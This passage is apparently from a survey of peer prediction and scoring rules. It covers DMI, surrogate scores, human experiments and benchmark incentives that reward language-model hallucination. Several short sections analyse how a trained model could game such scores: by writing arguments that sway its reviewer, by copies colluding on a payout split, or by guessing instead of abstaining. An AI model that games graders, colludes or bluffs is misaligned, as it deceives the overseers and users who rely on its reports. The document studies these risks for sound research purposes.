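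Dasgupta and Ghosh model graders who can only guess if they make no effort. They prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives graders a higher expected payoff, even if they differ in ability. This equilibrium is essentially the only one if each question has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted grader who is honest and right more than half the time.

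Rewarding only exact matches is too crude on a five-star scale, because a reviewer who gives four stars has reason to expect four or five from her colleague. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) describes a 2016 extension by Victor Shnayder and coauthors, called correlated agreement. The designer lists the pairs of answers that occur together more often than chance. She rewards two reviewers for giving a listed pair on the same question and penalizes them for giving one on different questions. If four and five stars are paired with the same answers on the list, the reviewer earns the same for either and has no reason to distinguish them.

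### Paying for information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck found a general principle behind such rules, which Kong (2021) summarizes in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*. Each person's average payment should equal the mutual information between her reports and her colleague's. Any measure of information works if it is zero for unrelated reports and obeys the data processing inequality.

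For the standard measure, due to Claude Shannon, the inequality takes one line to derive. Let X be the reviewer's impression, X′ her report and Y her colleague's report. We can add up what X and X′ together reveal about Y in either order:

I(X; Y) + I(X′; Y | X) = I(X′; Y) + I(X; Y | X′)

She based her report only on her impression and perhaps a coin flip. Once we know her impression, her report adds no information about Y, so the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(X′; Y) is at most I(X; Y). Changing her impressions by any rule before she reports them, which researchers call garbling, therefore can't raise her pay.

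In the example, honest reviewers share 0.066 units of information (using natural logarithms). If one of them reports half of her bad impressions as "good" to seem kind, the shared information falls to 0.022. If she always says "good", it falls to 0.

This argument shows that honesty is a best reply to any rule the colleague uses to turn his impressions into reports. Kong's guarantee doesn't contradict Lehmann's claim that, without access to the truth, no method can make honesty best whatever others do, because the guarantee is narrower. It allows ties, since every strategy earns 0 against a colleague who always says "good". It also assumes that the reviewers don't communicate and that each applies one rule to every question.

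The designer sees only the reports, so she has to estimate the information from them. A simple estimate from a few questions is misleading. If two people answer two questions by tossing fair coins, their answers are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, a quarter of the time, and the average estimate is 0.17, more than twice the information that honest reviewers share. More questions shrink this error, but no finite number of questions removes it for Shannon's measure.

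Kong and Schoenebeck avoid the estimate when reviewers report probabilities and the designer knows the prior. With two reviewers, an even prior and reports x and y, the rule that Zheng and colleagues present pays each reviewer ln(2xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y)). If both honestly report their beliefs of 0.8 or 0.2, each earns 0.066 on average, which is the mutual information. A reviewer who reports 1 instead of 0.8 after a good impression lowers her average payment in that case from 0.066 to 0.026. But two reviewers who always report 1 earn 0.69 each, so the designer still needs to compare reports across questions to make honest reporting earn the most.

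### Determinant mutual information

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, replaced Shannon's measure with one that a designer can estimate exactly. Arrange the probabilities of each pair of reports in a table:

| | Colleague says "good" | Colleague says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| She says "good" | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| She says "bad" | 0.16 | 0.34 |

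The determinant mutual information (DMI) is the absolute value of the table's determinant, here 0.34 · 0.34 − 0.16 · 0.16 = 0.09. For yes-or-no questions, the average reward in Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism is twice the signed determinant, which is why it came to 0.18.

Garbling multiplies this table by a second one, which lists how often she gives each report after each impression. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and the determinant of a table of reporting probabilities has an absolute value of at most 1. It equals 1 only if she reports honestly or permutes the labels. The kind reviewer's table has a determinant of 0.5, so her garbling halves the DMI to 0.045.

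With a fixed number of questions, the average payment is a sum of products of the table's entries, with at most one factor per question. Logarithms don't have this form, but the square of a two-by-two determinant does, with four factors in each product, so four questions are enough. Kong's rule splits the four papers into two pairs. In each pair, the reviewers score +1 if both call the same paper good and the other bad, −1 if they call opposite papers good and the others bad, and 0 if either gives both papers the same answer. The payment is the product of the two pair scores. Honest reviewers average 0.18 per pair, so their average payment is 0.0324. Two reviewers with opposite tastes score negatively on average on both pairs, but the product is still positive, so the designer doesn't need to know whether tastes agree.

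The payments vary greatly with so few questions. To cover $400 for reading four papers, the designer has to pay more than $12,300 per unit. The honest reviewer then receives nothing 92% of the time, wins $12,300 5.6% of the time and owes that amount 2.4% of the time. Adding a fixed sum to each payment can prevent the debt, but a reviewer who dislikes risk may still object to the lottery. Longer rating scales make the problem worse, because the rule needs 2C questions when there are C possible answers. On ten five-star questions, even two reviewers who always agree and use every rating equally often would earn anything in only about one of 680 batches.

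Kong also shows that the rule can rank reviewers by how informative their reports are about the true answers, even though nobody knows those answers. This requires at least three informative reviewers whose errors are independent given the true answers. The difference between two reviewers' average payments is then proportional to the difference between their reports' squared DMI with the true answers.

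### Correcting a noisy reference answer

A designer may have a reference answer that is sometimes wrong, such as a reviewer's verdict. Suppose she scores forecasts directly against the verdicts of a reviewer who is right 80% of the time. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 0.7 then does best to report 0.62, the probability that the reviewer will say yes. Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen developed surrogate scoring rules, which correct the score so that 0.7 is again the best report.

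Let S(x, 1) and S(x, 0) be the proper scores that report x would earn if the truth were yes or no. Let a be the chance that the reference says no when the truth is yes, and b the chance that it says yes when the truth is no. The designer wants scores R(x, 1) and R(x, 0), which depend only on the reference's answer, with the right average in both cases:

(1 − a) · R(x, 1) + a · R(x, 0) = S(x, 1)

b · R(x, 1) + (1 − b) · R(x, 0) = S(x, 0)

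Solving the two equations gives

R(x, 1) = [(1 − b) · S(x, 1) − a · S(x, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

R(x, 0) = [(1 − a) · S(x, 0) − b · S(x, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

With the Brier loss, a report of 0.7 and error rates of 0.2, the true losses are 0.09 for yes and 0.49 for no. The corrected losses are −0.043 if the reviewer says yes and 0.623 if the reviewer says no. If the truth is yes, the expected corrected loss is 0.8 · (−0.043) + 0.2 · 0.623 = 0.09. If the truth is no, it is 0.2 · (−0.043) + 0.8 · 0.623 = 0.49. The corrected score has the same expected value as the true score for every report, so it is also proper.

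The correction makes the score noisier. The gap between the two losses grows from 0.40 to 0.67 here, and would grow tenfold if the reviewer were right 55% of the time. If the reviewer were right half the time, the divisor would be zero and no correction would exist.

The designer can measure the error rates on questions with known answers, or infer them from three or more reviewers whose errors are independent given the truth. For any two of these reviewers, the determinant of their report table equals g(1 − g) times the product of their values of 1 − a − b, which in the example is 0.25 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.09. Three reviewers form three pairs, so if she knows g and that reviewers are right more often than wrong, she can use the three determinants to solve for each reviewer's 1 − a − b. The share of papers that each reviewer calls good then gives a and b separately.

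All of this assumes that the forecaster can't affect the reference's errors. Suppose she has no idea whether a claim is true, but can attach an argument that makes the reviewer say yes 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The designer still assumes error rates of 0.2, under which the reviewer would say yes 80% of the time only if such claims were always true. If the forecaster reports 1, her expected loss is 0.8 · (−0.333) + 0.2 · 1.333 = 0, compared with 0.25 if she honestly reports 0.5. A language model that writes the text its reviewer reads has this kind of influence. More data about the reviewer's past errors won't help if the reviewer made those errors without seeing the argument.

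The assumption can also fail without influence. A forecaster who has read the same mistaken article as the reviewer can predict his error on that question, and she gains by forecasting it. Zheng and colleagues list the method among those that assume independence given the truth.

### What the designer has to know

For each answer a reviewer could give, her expected pay is a linear function of the probability that her colleague will say "good". With two possible answers, the lines cross at one cutoff. Honesty can be strictly best only if good impressions lead to beliefs above the cutoff and bad impressions lead to beliefs below it. In the product example of Miller and colleagues, customers who liked the product put that probability at 71% and the others put it at 54%, so a cutoff of 60% works. For a less popular product, the beliefs might be 40% and 26%, and no single cutoff works for both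 products.

With many questions, the designer can observe how often the colleague says "good" overall and use that rate as the cutoff. The cutoff would be 65% for the first product and about 30% for the second. The rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh applies this cutoff without calculating it, because the subtracted term gives "good" the higher expected score whenever the reviewer's belief is above the overall rate.

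Zheng and colleagues prove a general version for rules that pay for each question separately. Honesty can be a strict equilibrium in every situation the designer considers possible if and only if two conditions hold. First, for each overall rate of the others' reports, regions with straight boundaries separate the beliefs behind different honest reports. Second, these boundaries change with the overall rate in a way the designer can estimate from the questions she has. If she knows too little about how impressions are related, no such rule can make honesty a strict equilibrium in all of these situations.

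They also show that if two people's information is independent given the truth and the designer is unsure of its distribution, such a rule can elicit full probabilities over the possible states but not a simpler average of them. For example, if papers may be excellent, sound or flawed, the rule can't elicit only the probability of "flawed".

### How many questions an exact rule needs

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, study exact rules that must work for every possible relation between two people's impressions. They prove that with three or fewer questions, any such rule gives an average score of zero. With four or five yes-or-no questions, squared DMI is the only one, up to rescaling. With six or more, there are others. Kong (2021) had already built a large family of them, some of which give better incentives to make an effort.

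Dasgupta and Ghosh need only three questions because they use the determinant with its sign, which rewards honesty only if impressions agree more often than they would by chance. Squaring the determinant removes this assumption but doubles the number of factors. Aznag and colleagues also find a rule that uses a random number of questions, fewer than three on average, though it may sometimes need many more.

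*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the bound to longer scales. When each person has n possible answers, 2n questions are necessary and sufficient. If two people have scales of different lengths, any exact rule with a fixed number of questions pays the person with the longer scale zero on average.

To see why, suppose a reviewer has three possible answers and her colleague has two. Kong first proves that the average payment must be zero whenever one of the reviewer's three answers never occurs. A reviewer who knew what her colleague would say would need only two of her answers, so she would earn zero. Any real impression is a garbled version of that knowledge, so it can't earn more. A reviewer who rates on a five-star scale therefore earns nothing when compared with one who answers only yes or no.

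Exact rules can also miss real information when the scales match. In Kong's example with three answers, the first two carry information about the colleague's report and the third, say "unsure", carries none. The third row of the table is then the average of the other two, so the determinant is zero, and every exact rule for three answers gives a score of zero.

Kong's rule uses four questions, works for scales of any length, and pays a positive amount on average whenever the reports are related. It protects only against reviewers who permute their labels at random, ignore their impressions, or mix the two. A reviewer can still gain by merging answers. In one example, two of a reviewer's three answers imply the same thing about her colleague's report, and using one answer for both raises her average pay from 1/12 to 1/9.

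A designer with very many questions can avoid most of these restrictions. She can learn which answers tend to occur together, or set payments equal to an estimate of Shannon information. As the number of questions grows, the possible gain from lying shrinks and payments depend less on chance.

### Limits that more questions leave in place

If both reviewers swap the labels, every rule in this section pays them the same as for honesty. Zheng and colleagues give the general condition for avoiding this. If the names of the labels were removed from a person's answers, the designer would have to be able to restore them from how the answers relate to everyone else's. She can't do this when good and bad papers are equally common, however many papers there are. But if she knows that 70% of the papers are good and that reviewers are right 80% of the time, she can tell honest reviewers, who will call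 about 62% of the papers good, from reviewers who swap the labels, who will call about 38% good. A few papers of known quality would also let her tell them apart.

The guarantees for mutual information assume that each person uses the same rule for every question, but reviewers who see a whole batch may avoid rejecting everything in it. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) proves that a reviewer can't gain by basing her reports on the whole batch if her colleagues use one rule throughout. The guarantee fails if reviewers vary their answers together. Two reviewers who ignore four papers and both answer "good, bad, good, bad" earn 1 every time. In Frongillo's example, honest reviewers with identical impressions earn only 1/4 on average, and our two reviewers would earn 0.0324 by answering honestly.

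Designers usually respond by showing each reviewer the papers in a different random order. This reduces the average payment for the fixed pattern to zero. But reviewers can sort the titles alphabetically and apply the pattern to the sorted list. If the designer pairs the papers at random, reviewers who do this earn 2/3 on average, still about 20 times as much as they would for reporting honestly.

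Another problem arises when people know more than they can report. A reviewer may see a paper as anything from hopeless to brilliant but have to say "good" or "bad". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that most equilibria of several well-known yes-or-no mechanisms disappear in this situation. Suppose an editor wants "good" to mean the top fifth, and two reviewers' impressions follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. A reviewer whose paper is exactly at the cutoff thinks her colleague has a 31% chance of saying "good". The overall rate is only 20%, so under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh she gains by saying "good" too. Her best reply is to say it for the top 41% of papers. If the two reviewers keep adjusting to each other, the cutoff moves until both call half of the papers good. Adding papers would not solve this, because it would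 only help the reviewers estimate the overall rate.

The most serious limit is that reviewers can base their reports on a shared feature that takes little effort to see. Suppose half of the papers have a colon in the title, whatever their quality, and both reviewers say "good" for those papers and "bad" for the rest, without reading any of them. They always agree about the same paper and agree about different papers half the time, so they earn 0.50 each instead of 0.18. The DMI rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and Shannon information from 0.066 to 0.69.

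The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the colon is separate information, not a garbled version of the reviewer's impression. Both reviewers see the colon, and they agree on it more reliably than they agree about the paper. Reporting a feature that both read perfectly scores higher than honest reporting if the feature occurs in between 10% and 90% of the papers. Reporting a feature that occurs in half the papers but is harder to read also scores higher if each reviewer reads it correctly more than 80% of the time.

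Reporting colons is also stable, because a reviewer who reads carefully earns nothing from a colleague who reports colons. If a share h of her colleagues is honest and the rest report colons, honesty earns her 0.18h and reporting colons earns her 0.50(1 − h), so honesty earns more only if h is above 74%. A small chance of a trusted grader, which was enough in the model of Dasgupta and Ghosh, is not enough here.

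With more questions, the designer becomes surer that the reviewers share information, but she doesn't learn what it is about. Kong notes that Gao and coauthors studied such low-effort signals, and that she and Schoenebeck dealt with them by assuming that more sophisticated people know what less sophisticated people believe. Without that assumption, the designer has to check some reports against the truth.

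## Experiments with people

The proofs assume that reporters work out which report pays best and then give it. Researchers can test this most cleanly by telling a person the probability, because they then know what she should believe.

### Explaining a rule that rewards the truth

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, ran such a test with undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the researchers picked a red or a blue urn at random, told the students the chance that it was red, for example eight in ten, and asked them how likely red was. A student who reported q won an $8 prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. This rule turns the Brier score into a chance of winning a prize, so in theory a student's attitude to risk shouldn't matter. The researchers told every student that the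 most accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed only in what else they learned.

| What the students learned about the payments | False reports | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
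| The exact chances and a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Explaining the incentives in detail nearly doubled the rate of false reports. The errors averaged about 17 percentage points. When the exact chances were on the screen, most of the errors were toward 50%. Another group of 60 started with only the general statement, but after each round they saw the chance of winning they had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

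A student who knows that the chance is 80% may be tempted to report 70%, because this lowers her overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83% and raises her chance of winning if the urn turns out blue from 36% to 51%. One student explained that reporting 50% secured a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. Measured risk attitudes didn't predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues also showed 162 other people only the menu of winning chances, without asking about beliefs, and most of them failed to pick the option with the best overall chance. That suggests that people misreport because of how they value the payments, not because the question confuses them. Explaining an ordinary Brier payment in money had a similar effect, raising false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

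Such errors can change what a researcher concludes. In a 2007 study, Niederle and Vesterlund found that men were more confident than women about winning a contest. Danz and colleagues repeated the study with 142 students and used the prize method to ask them how likely they thought they were to rank first. When students were not told the exact payments, men gave themselves a chance about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. When students were told the payments, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

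*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, confirmed the pull toward 50%. It reanalyzed the original laboratory data, so it checks the analysis but not whether new people behave the same way. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, collected new data online to compare several truth-rewarding methods with simply asking people what they believed. The methods with stronger theoretical support did not always produce better data.

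Payment can still help. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which truth-rewarding rules beat other payment rules, which in turn beat no payment. Their own experiment couldn't measure how much payment encourages people to think harder, because they had told the students the answer. But the theorem applies to someone who wants the highest overall chance of winning, and many people who could see the chances didn't maximize theirs. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise answers, such as whether a probability is above 30%, because the payments can then be simpler and the loss from a wrong answer larger.

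### Players who learned to agree

When nobody can check the answer, participants also have to guess what the others will do. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction on 1,988 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each player imagined being a child who gets a candy from one of two equally likely houses. One house gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give gummy bears. A clown then asks each child which candy she got and pays her according to her claim and the others' claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk but could see a summary of earlier claims.

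The first payment rule gave each player an average of $0.91 if everyone was honest, $1.20 if everyone always claimed gummy bears, and $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. Players received their average over all rounds as a bonus. By the end, about 46% of the groups had settled on always claiming M&M's and only 5% on honesty. Gao and colleagues then made the two uninformative equilibria pay the same, hoping that players would find it harder to choose between them. But gummy bears were slightly more common, and 36% of the groups settled on claiming them, while fewer than 4% settled on honesty.

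They next tried two rules for groups of four that depended on all the claims. Identical claims were not an equilibrium under the first rule, and the second paid $0.15 for identical claims and $0.50 for honesty. Both rules discouraged identical claims as intended, and fewer than 2% of the groups settled on them under the second. But no group settled on honesty under either rule, and only 16% to 20% of the players were honest throughout.

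For comparison, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they had no financial reason to.

These results are consistent with the theorem that honesty is an equilibrium. But Miller and colleagues also expected people to gravitate toward the honest equilibrium, and in this experiment they didn't. Lehmann points out that gaming was easy to learn because the payments were simple and there were many rounds. The design also favored flat pay, because each player could see her candy and so could report it honestly without effort. Players on flat pay had no group to coordinate with, so the conditions differed in more than the payment rule.

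The results are somewhat different when answering well takes effort. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee on peer betting, in which people bet on whether an answer will be more common among others than a stated price implies. Participants had to say which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one, and they could draw a marble from it if they first did an unpaid chore. People who bet on the actual answer did the most chores, followed by those on peer betting and then those on flat pay. More chores led to better answers. Unlike most researchers in this field, Baillon and coauthors explained the payments fully and gave no hint that honesty was best. But a closely related method had no effect on truthfulness in a separate study. Lehmann also reports small improvements in data quality when other researchers used a form of peer prediction for grading in a real class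 and for surveys of online workers. In both cases, it isn't clear that participants understood the mechanism. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise call the evidence mixed and say that it depends on details such as whether honest reporting takes effort.

### Truth serum, or a statement about it

Researchers have tested Prelec's truth serum more often than any other method of this kind, but mostly without explaining it to participants. In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Gao and colleagues report that more psychologists admitted to such practices in the group with truth serum incentives than in the control group. The researchers couldn't check the answers, but the higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess to something embarrassing.

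In experiments that Lehmann reviews, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and technical terms they recognized, and included some made-up ones so that they could check some of the answers. People in the truth serum group, who were told that honesty would earn them the most, claimed to recognize fewer items and were better at spotting the made-up ones. When the researchers also paid a small bonus for each item a person claimed to recognize, people on flat pay claimed many more made-up items, but this bias almost disappeared in the truth serum group.

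In another of their experiments, people making real donations gave away 44% of their earnings. People who only said what they would donate claimed 77%, and those who did so under the truth serum claimed 47%. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when students voted on donating to a public good. The share in favor was 40% when the vote counted, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical and included the truth serum statement. Warning students that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked as well as the truth serum statement.

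Lehmann objects that most of these experiments test the statement that honesty pays, not the scoring rule. People who believe the statement may be honest whether or not the researcher computes any score. Frank and coauthors, for example, paid people extra for reporting heads or high dice rolls and told some of them that an algorithm could detect the truth. Telling them this reduced cheating, and showing them their scores added little. In at least one other study, the statement would have been false, because honesty did not maximize people's expected reward.

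The best evidence for the rule itself comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec said nothing about honesty and only showed people their scores after each answer. People claimed to recognize fewer made-up items as the survey went on, as we'd expect if they were learning from the scores. But this is a single experiment on one kind of question, where false claims happened to lower people's scores.

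### Predicting better forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, members of a group earn more the closer their group's median forecast is to another group's. Karger and coauthors (2021) tested the idea with 1,284 people recruited online. As Lehmann describes it, each person made ten forecasts under one of three arrangements. Some received no reward for accuracy, some received a proper score based on the actual outcome, and some earned more by predicting the forecasts of a team of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

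Participants rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' forecasts were significantly more accurate than those without a reward, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those rewarded by the proper score. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the proper-score group. This is the most encouraging result for scoring without outcomes.

The experiment tests a favorable case, though. The participants probably thought that the superforecasters knew more than they did, so the best way to predict them was to work out the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is best under a similar condition, when the last person in the market is much better informed than the others. The participants also couldn't coordinate with the superforecasters, who were scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Lehmann doubts that the result carries over to groups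 of equal skill that predict each other, and thinks that an expert might leave out private information that the other group is unlikely to have.

Karger and coauthors also had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect Covid deaths. The medians were fairly similar. But two teams that read the same news could agree and both be wrong. Nobody will learn the right answer for policies that no government tried.

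A related method scores each person against a combination of everyone's forecasts. Atanasov and coauthors (2025) found that it improved accuracy on low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did. The method suits such events because it can score forecasts without waiting for one to happen, which may take a very long time.

### Testing a score on forecasts people already made

A designer can also test whether a score would have identified the best forecasters. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) did this in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* with their method for correcting a noisy reference answer. They took 14 sets of forecasts by real people, used a randomly chosen peer's forecast as the reference, and estimated its error rates from the forecasts alone. The resulting scores tracked the forecasters' true accuracy better than those from earlier peer prediction methods.

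The method assumes that people's information is independent once the truth is known. That can't be exactly right, because forecasters read the same newspapers, but the test suggests it was close enough to rank people on these questions. To rule out reversed reports, the designer also has to know whether more than half of the events happen.

But the people in these datasets weren't trying to score well under the new rule, so the test shows only that the score correlates with accuracy before anyone optimizes it. By Goodhart's law, that correlation may weaken once people start optimizing the score.

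A replication market poses the same difficulty. Psychologists traded on which findings would hold up in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated earlier psychology experiments. As Lehmann recounts, the market predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers, Forsell and coauthors, paid the traders according to the final prices, and none of them objected. Lehmann doesn't count this as a successful self-resolving market, because the traders believed that real results would settle their bets and so had the incentives of an ordinary prediction market while trading. To test a self-resolving market, the organizers would have had to announce the payment rule before trading began.

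### Occasional checks by a trusted grader

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider a designer who can sometimes consult a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant in a course where students grade one another's essays. The designer could compare a student's grades with the assistant's on some essays and with another student's on the rest. Or she could reward the student for agreeing with the assistant on some essays and give a flat reward for the others.

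Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for all the applicable peer prediction methods they know of, the combination needs more checks than checking alone, even though it uses more information. This is because students can agree on something easy to observe, such as the number of grammatical mistakes, just as the reviewers in the previous section could agree on colons in titles.

Those reviewers are right 80% of the time, and reading a paper costs them $100. Suppose the designer uses the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh and pays $2,000 per unit. Honest reviewers earn an average of $360 a paper, or $260 after the cost of reading, while reviewers who report colons earn $1,000 without reading. If the designer replaces the colleague with an equally accurate trusted grader on some papers, reporting colons earns nothing on those papers. Honest reviewers then earn more than those who report colons only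 if she checks at least 74% of the papers. If she instead pays a flat fee for the unchecked papers, reporting colons earns only the fee. A careful reviewer still gains an average of $360 from each check, so checking 28% of the papers covers the cost of reading.

The flat-fee version also gives a stronger guarantee, since honest, careful work is best for each reviewer whatever the others do. Under the combination, honesty is only the equilibrium that gives everyone the highest reward. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had earlier introduced a grading system of the flat-fee kind and reported that it worked well over three years in a large class. They proved that it needs fewer checks than the combination, but they didn't run the two systems side by side.

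De Alfaro and coauthors (2015) proposed a different way to keep using peer prediction. They arrange students in layers. Teaching assistants check the top layer, which serves as the reference for the layer below, and so on down. Honesty is the only equilibrium because each layer has an honest one to match. But every student must know their layer, and the top layer faces stricter checks than everyone else.

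All of this depends on a grader who can judge the work, even if imperfectly. Rare checks also require large payments. If the designer can check only 1% of the papers, she has to pay more than $55,000 per unit, so the reviewer's income depends heavily on which papers happen to be checked.

### From people to stronger optimizers

Some of the failures in these experiments are specific to people. Training on average reward is risk-neutral, so it gives a model no incentive to hedge between the red and the blue urn as the students did. A proper score on known outcomes may therefore work better in training than it did in Pittsburgh.

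Some of the successes also depended on honesty that people brought to the experiments. Most people told the truth about their candy for a flat fee, and many were more honest after someone told them that honesty would pay. A language model may also start with honest habits learned from human writing, but if dishonest reports score higher, training will tend to weaken those habits. So the truth serum experiments that relied on telling people that honesty would pay are poor evidence about what training on the same score would do.

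Experiments in which people exploit a rule are better evidence of how a trained model will behave than experiments in which they don't. The candy players found the M&M's equilibrium within 20 rounds, without talking to each other, in a game that typically lasted five minutes. A training procedure that tries vastly more reports and reinforces whatever scores well should be at least as likely to find it. People who fail to exploit a rule may have had too little time or too little to gain, as may be true of the participants who made ten forecasts for Karger and coauthors.

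The last of the candy rules paid $0.50 for honesty and $0.15 for identical claims, but it paid more for another form of collusion. If three players claim M&M's and the fourth claims gummy bears, the three get $1.50 each and the fourth gets $0.10, an average of $1.15. By taking turns as the odd one out, the players could all have earned more than twice as much as by being honest, but they averaged $0.57. The three-to-one split isn't an equilibrium, because the fourth player could gain five cents by switching to M&M's, so an analysis that considers one player at a time would miss it. Copies of a single model trained on their average reward don't choose separately, so they would have an incentive to learn the split.

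## Scoring in use: benchmarks and forecasting platforms

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Forecasting websites rank, and sometimes pay, people by their scores. Several of these scores create an incentive to misreport, and anyone can calculate its strength from the published rules.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks grade only correctness, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps explain why language models keep hallucinating (confidently stating plausible falsehoods). When they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, each model invented a different answer.

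"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so bluffing may score higher than abstaining there too. Some benchmarks reward abstention. In BBQ, a test for social bias, the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell, but HELM, which runs one of the four leaderboards, lists BBQ on a separate safety page.

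Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% has a calibration error of zero.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The company's newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

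### Putting a price on errors

A penalty for errors can remove the reward for guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only if p is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right then expects 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 from answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right expects 0.6 − 0.4 · 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the article, gives the penalty for this threshold as 2. That is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. Some human exams work this way, including India's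 JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Like accuracy, this score is proper but not strictly proper, because the model's best choice depends only on whether its confidence is above the threshold. A tester can learn more by varying the threshold. Suppose the tester draws the score for abstaining, t, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever t is below some level x. If its answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is px + (1 − x²)/2, which is highest at x = p, where it equals (1 + p²)/2. Pęski and Stewart use the same lottery to elicit confidence. The maximum rises with p, so a model can't gain by choosing an answer it is likely to get wrong.

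Error penalties are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right threshold for answering depends on the use, since a wrong elevator capacity can do far more harm than a wrong acronym. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers have no reason to agree on which is right. If it is stated, the best policy at every penalty is to answer when the chance of being right is above the stated threshold. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because separate tests for hallucination rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

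A February 2026 test of the idea compared four frontier models' scores on SimpleQA with and without a simple check to reduce hallucinations. In the check, a model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rubric not stated | Penalty of 1, rubric not stated | No penalty, rubric stated | Penalty of 1, rubric stated |
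|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check cut the share of wrong answers (the gap between the first two columns) from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, with smaller reductions for Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check. When the question stated the rubric, the check raised every score.

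Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so for the third column Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column come from the second attempt, and they don't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

They also tried penalties of 3 and 9. In nearly every case, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by never answering.

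### Objections and early use

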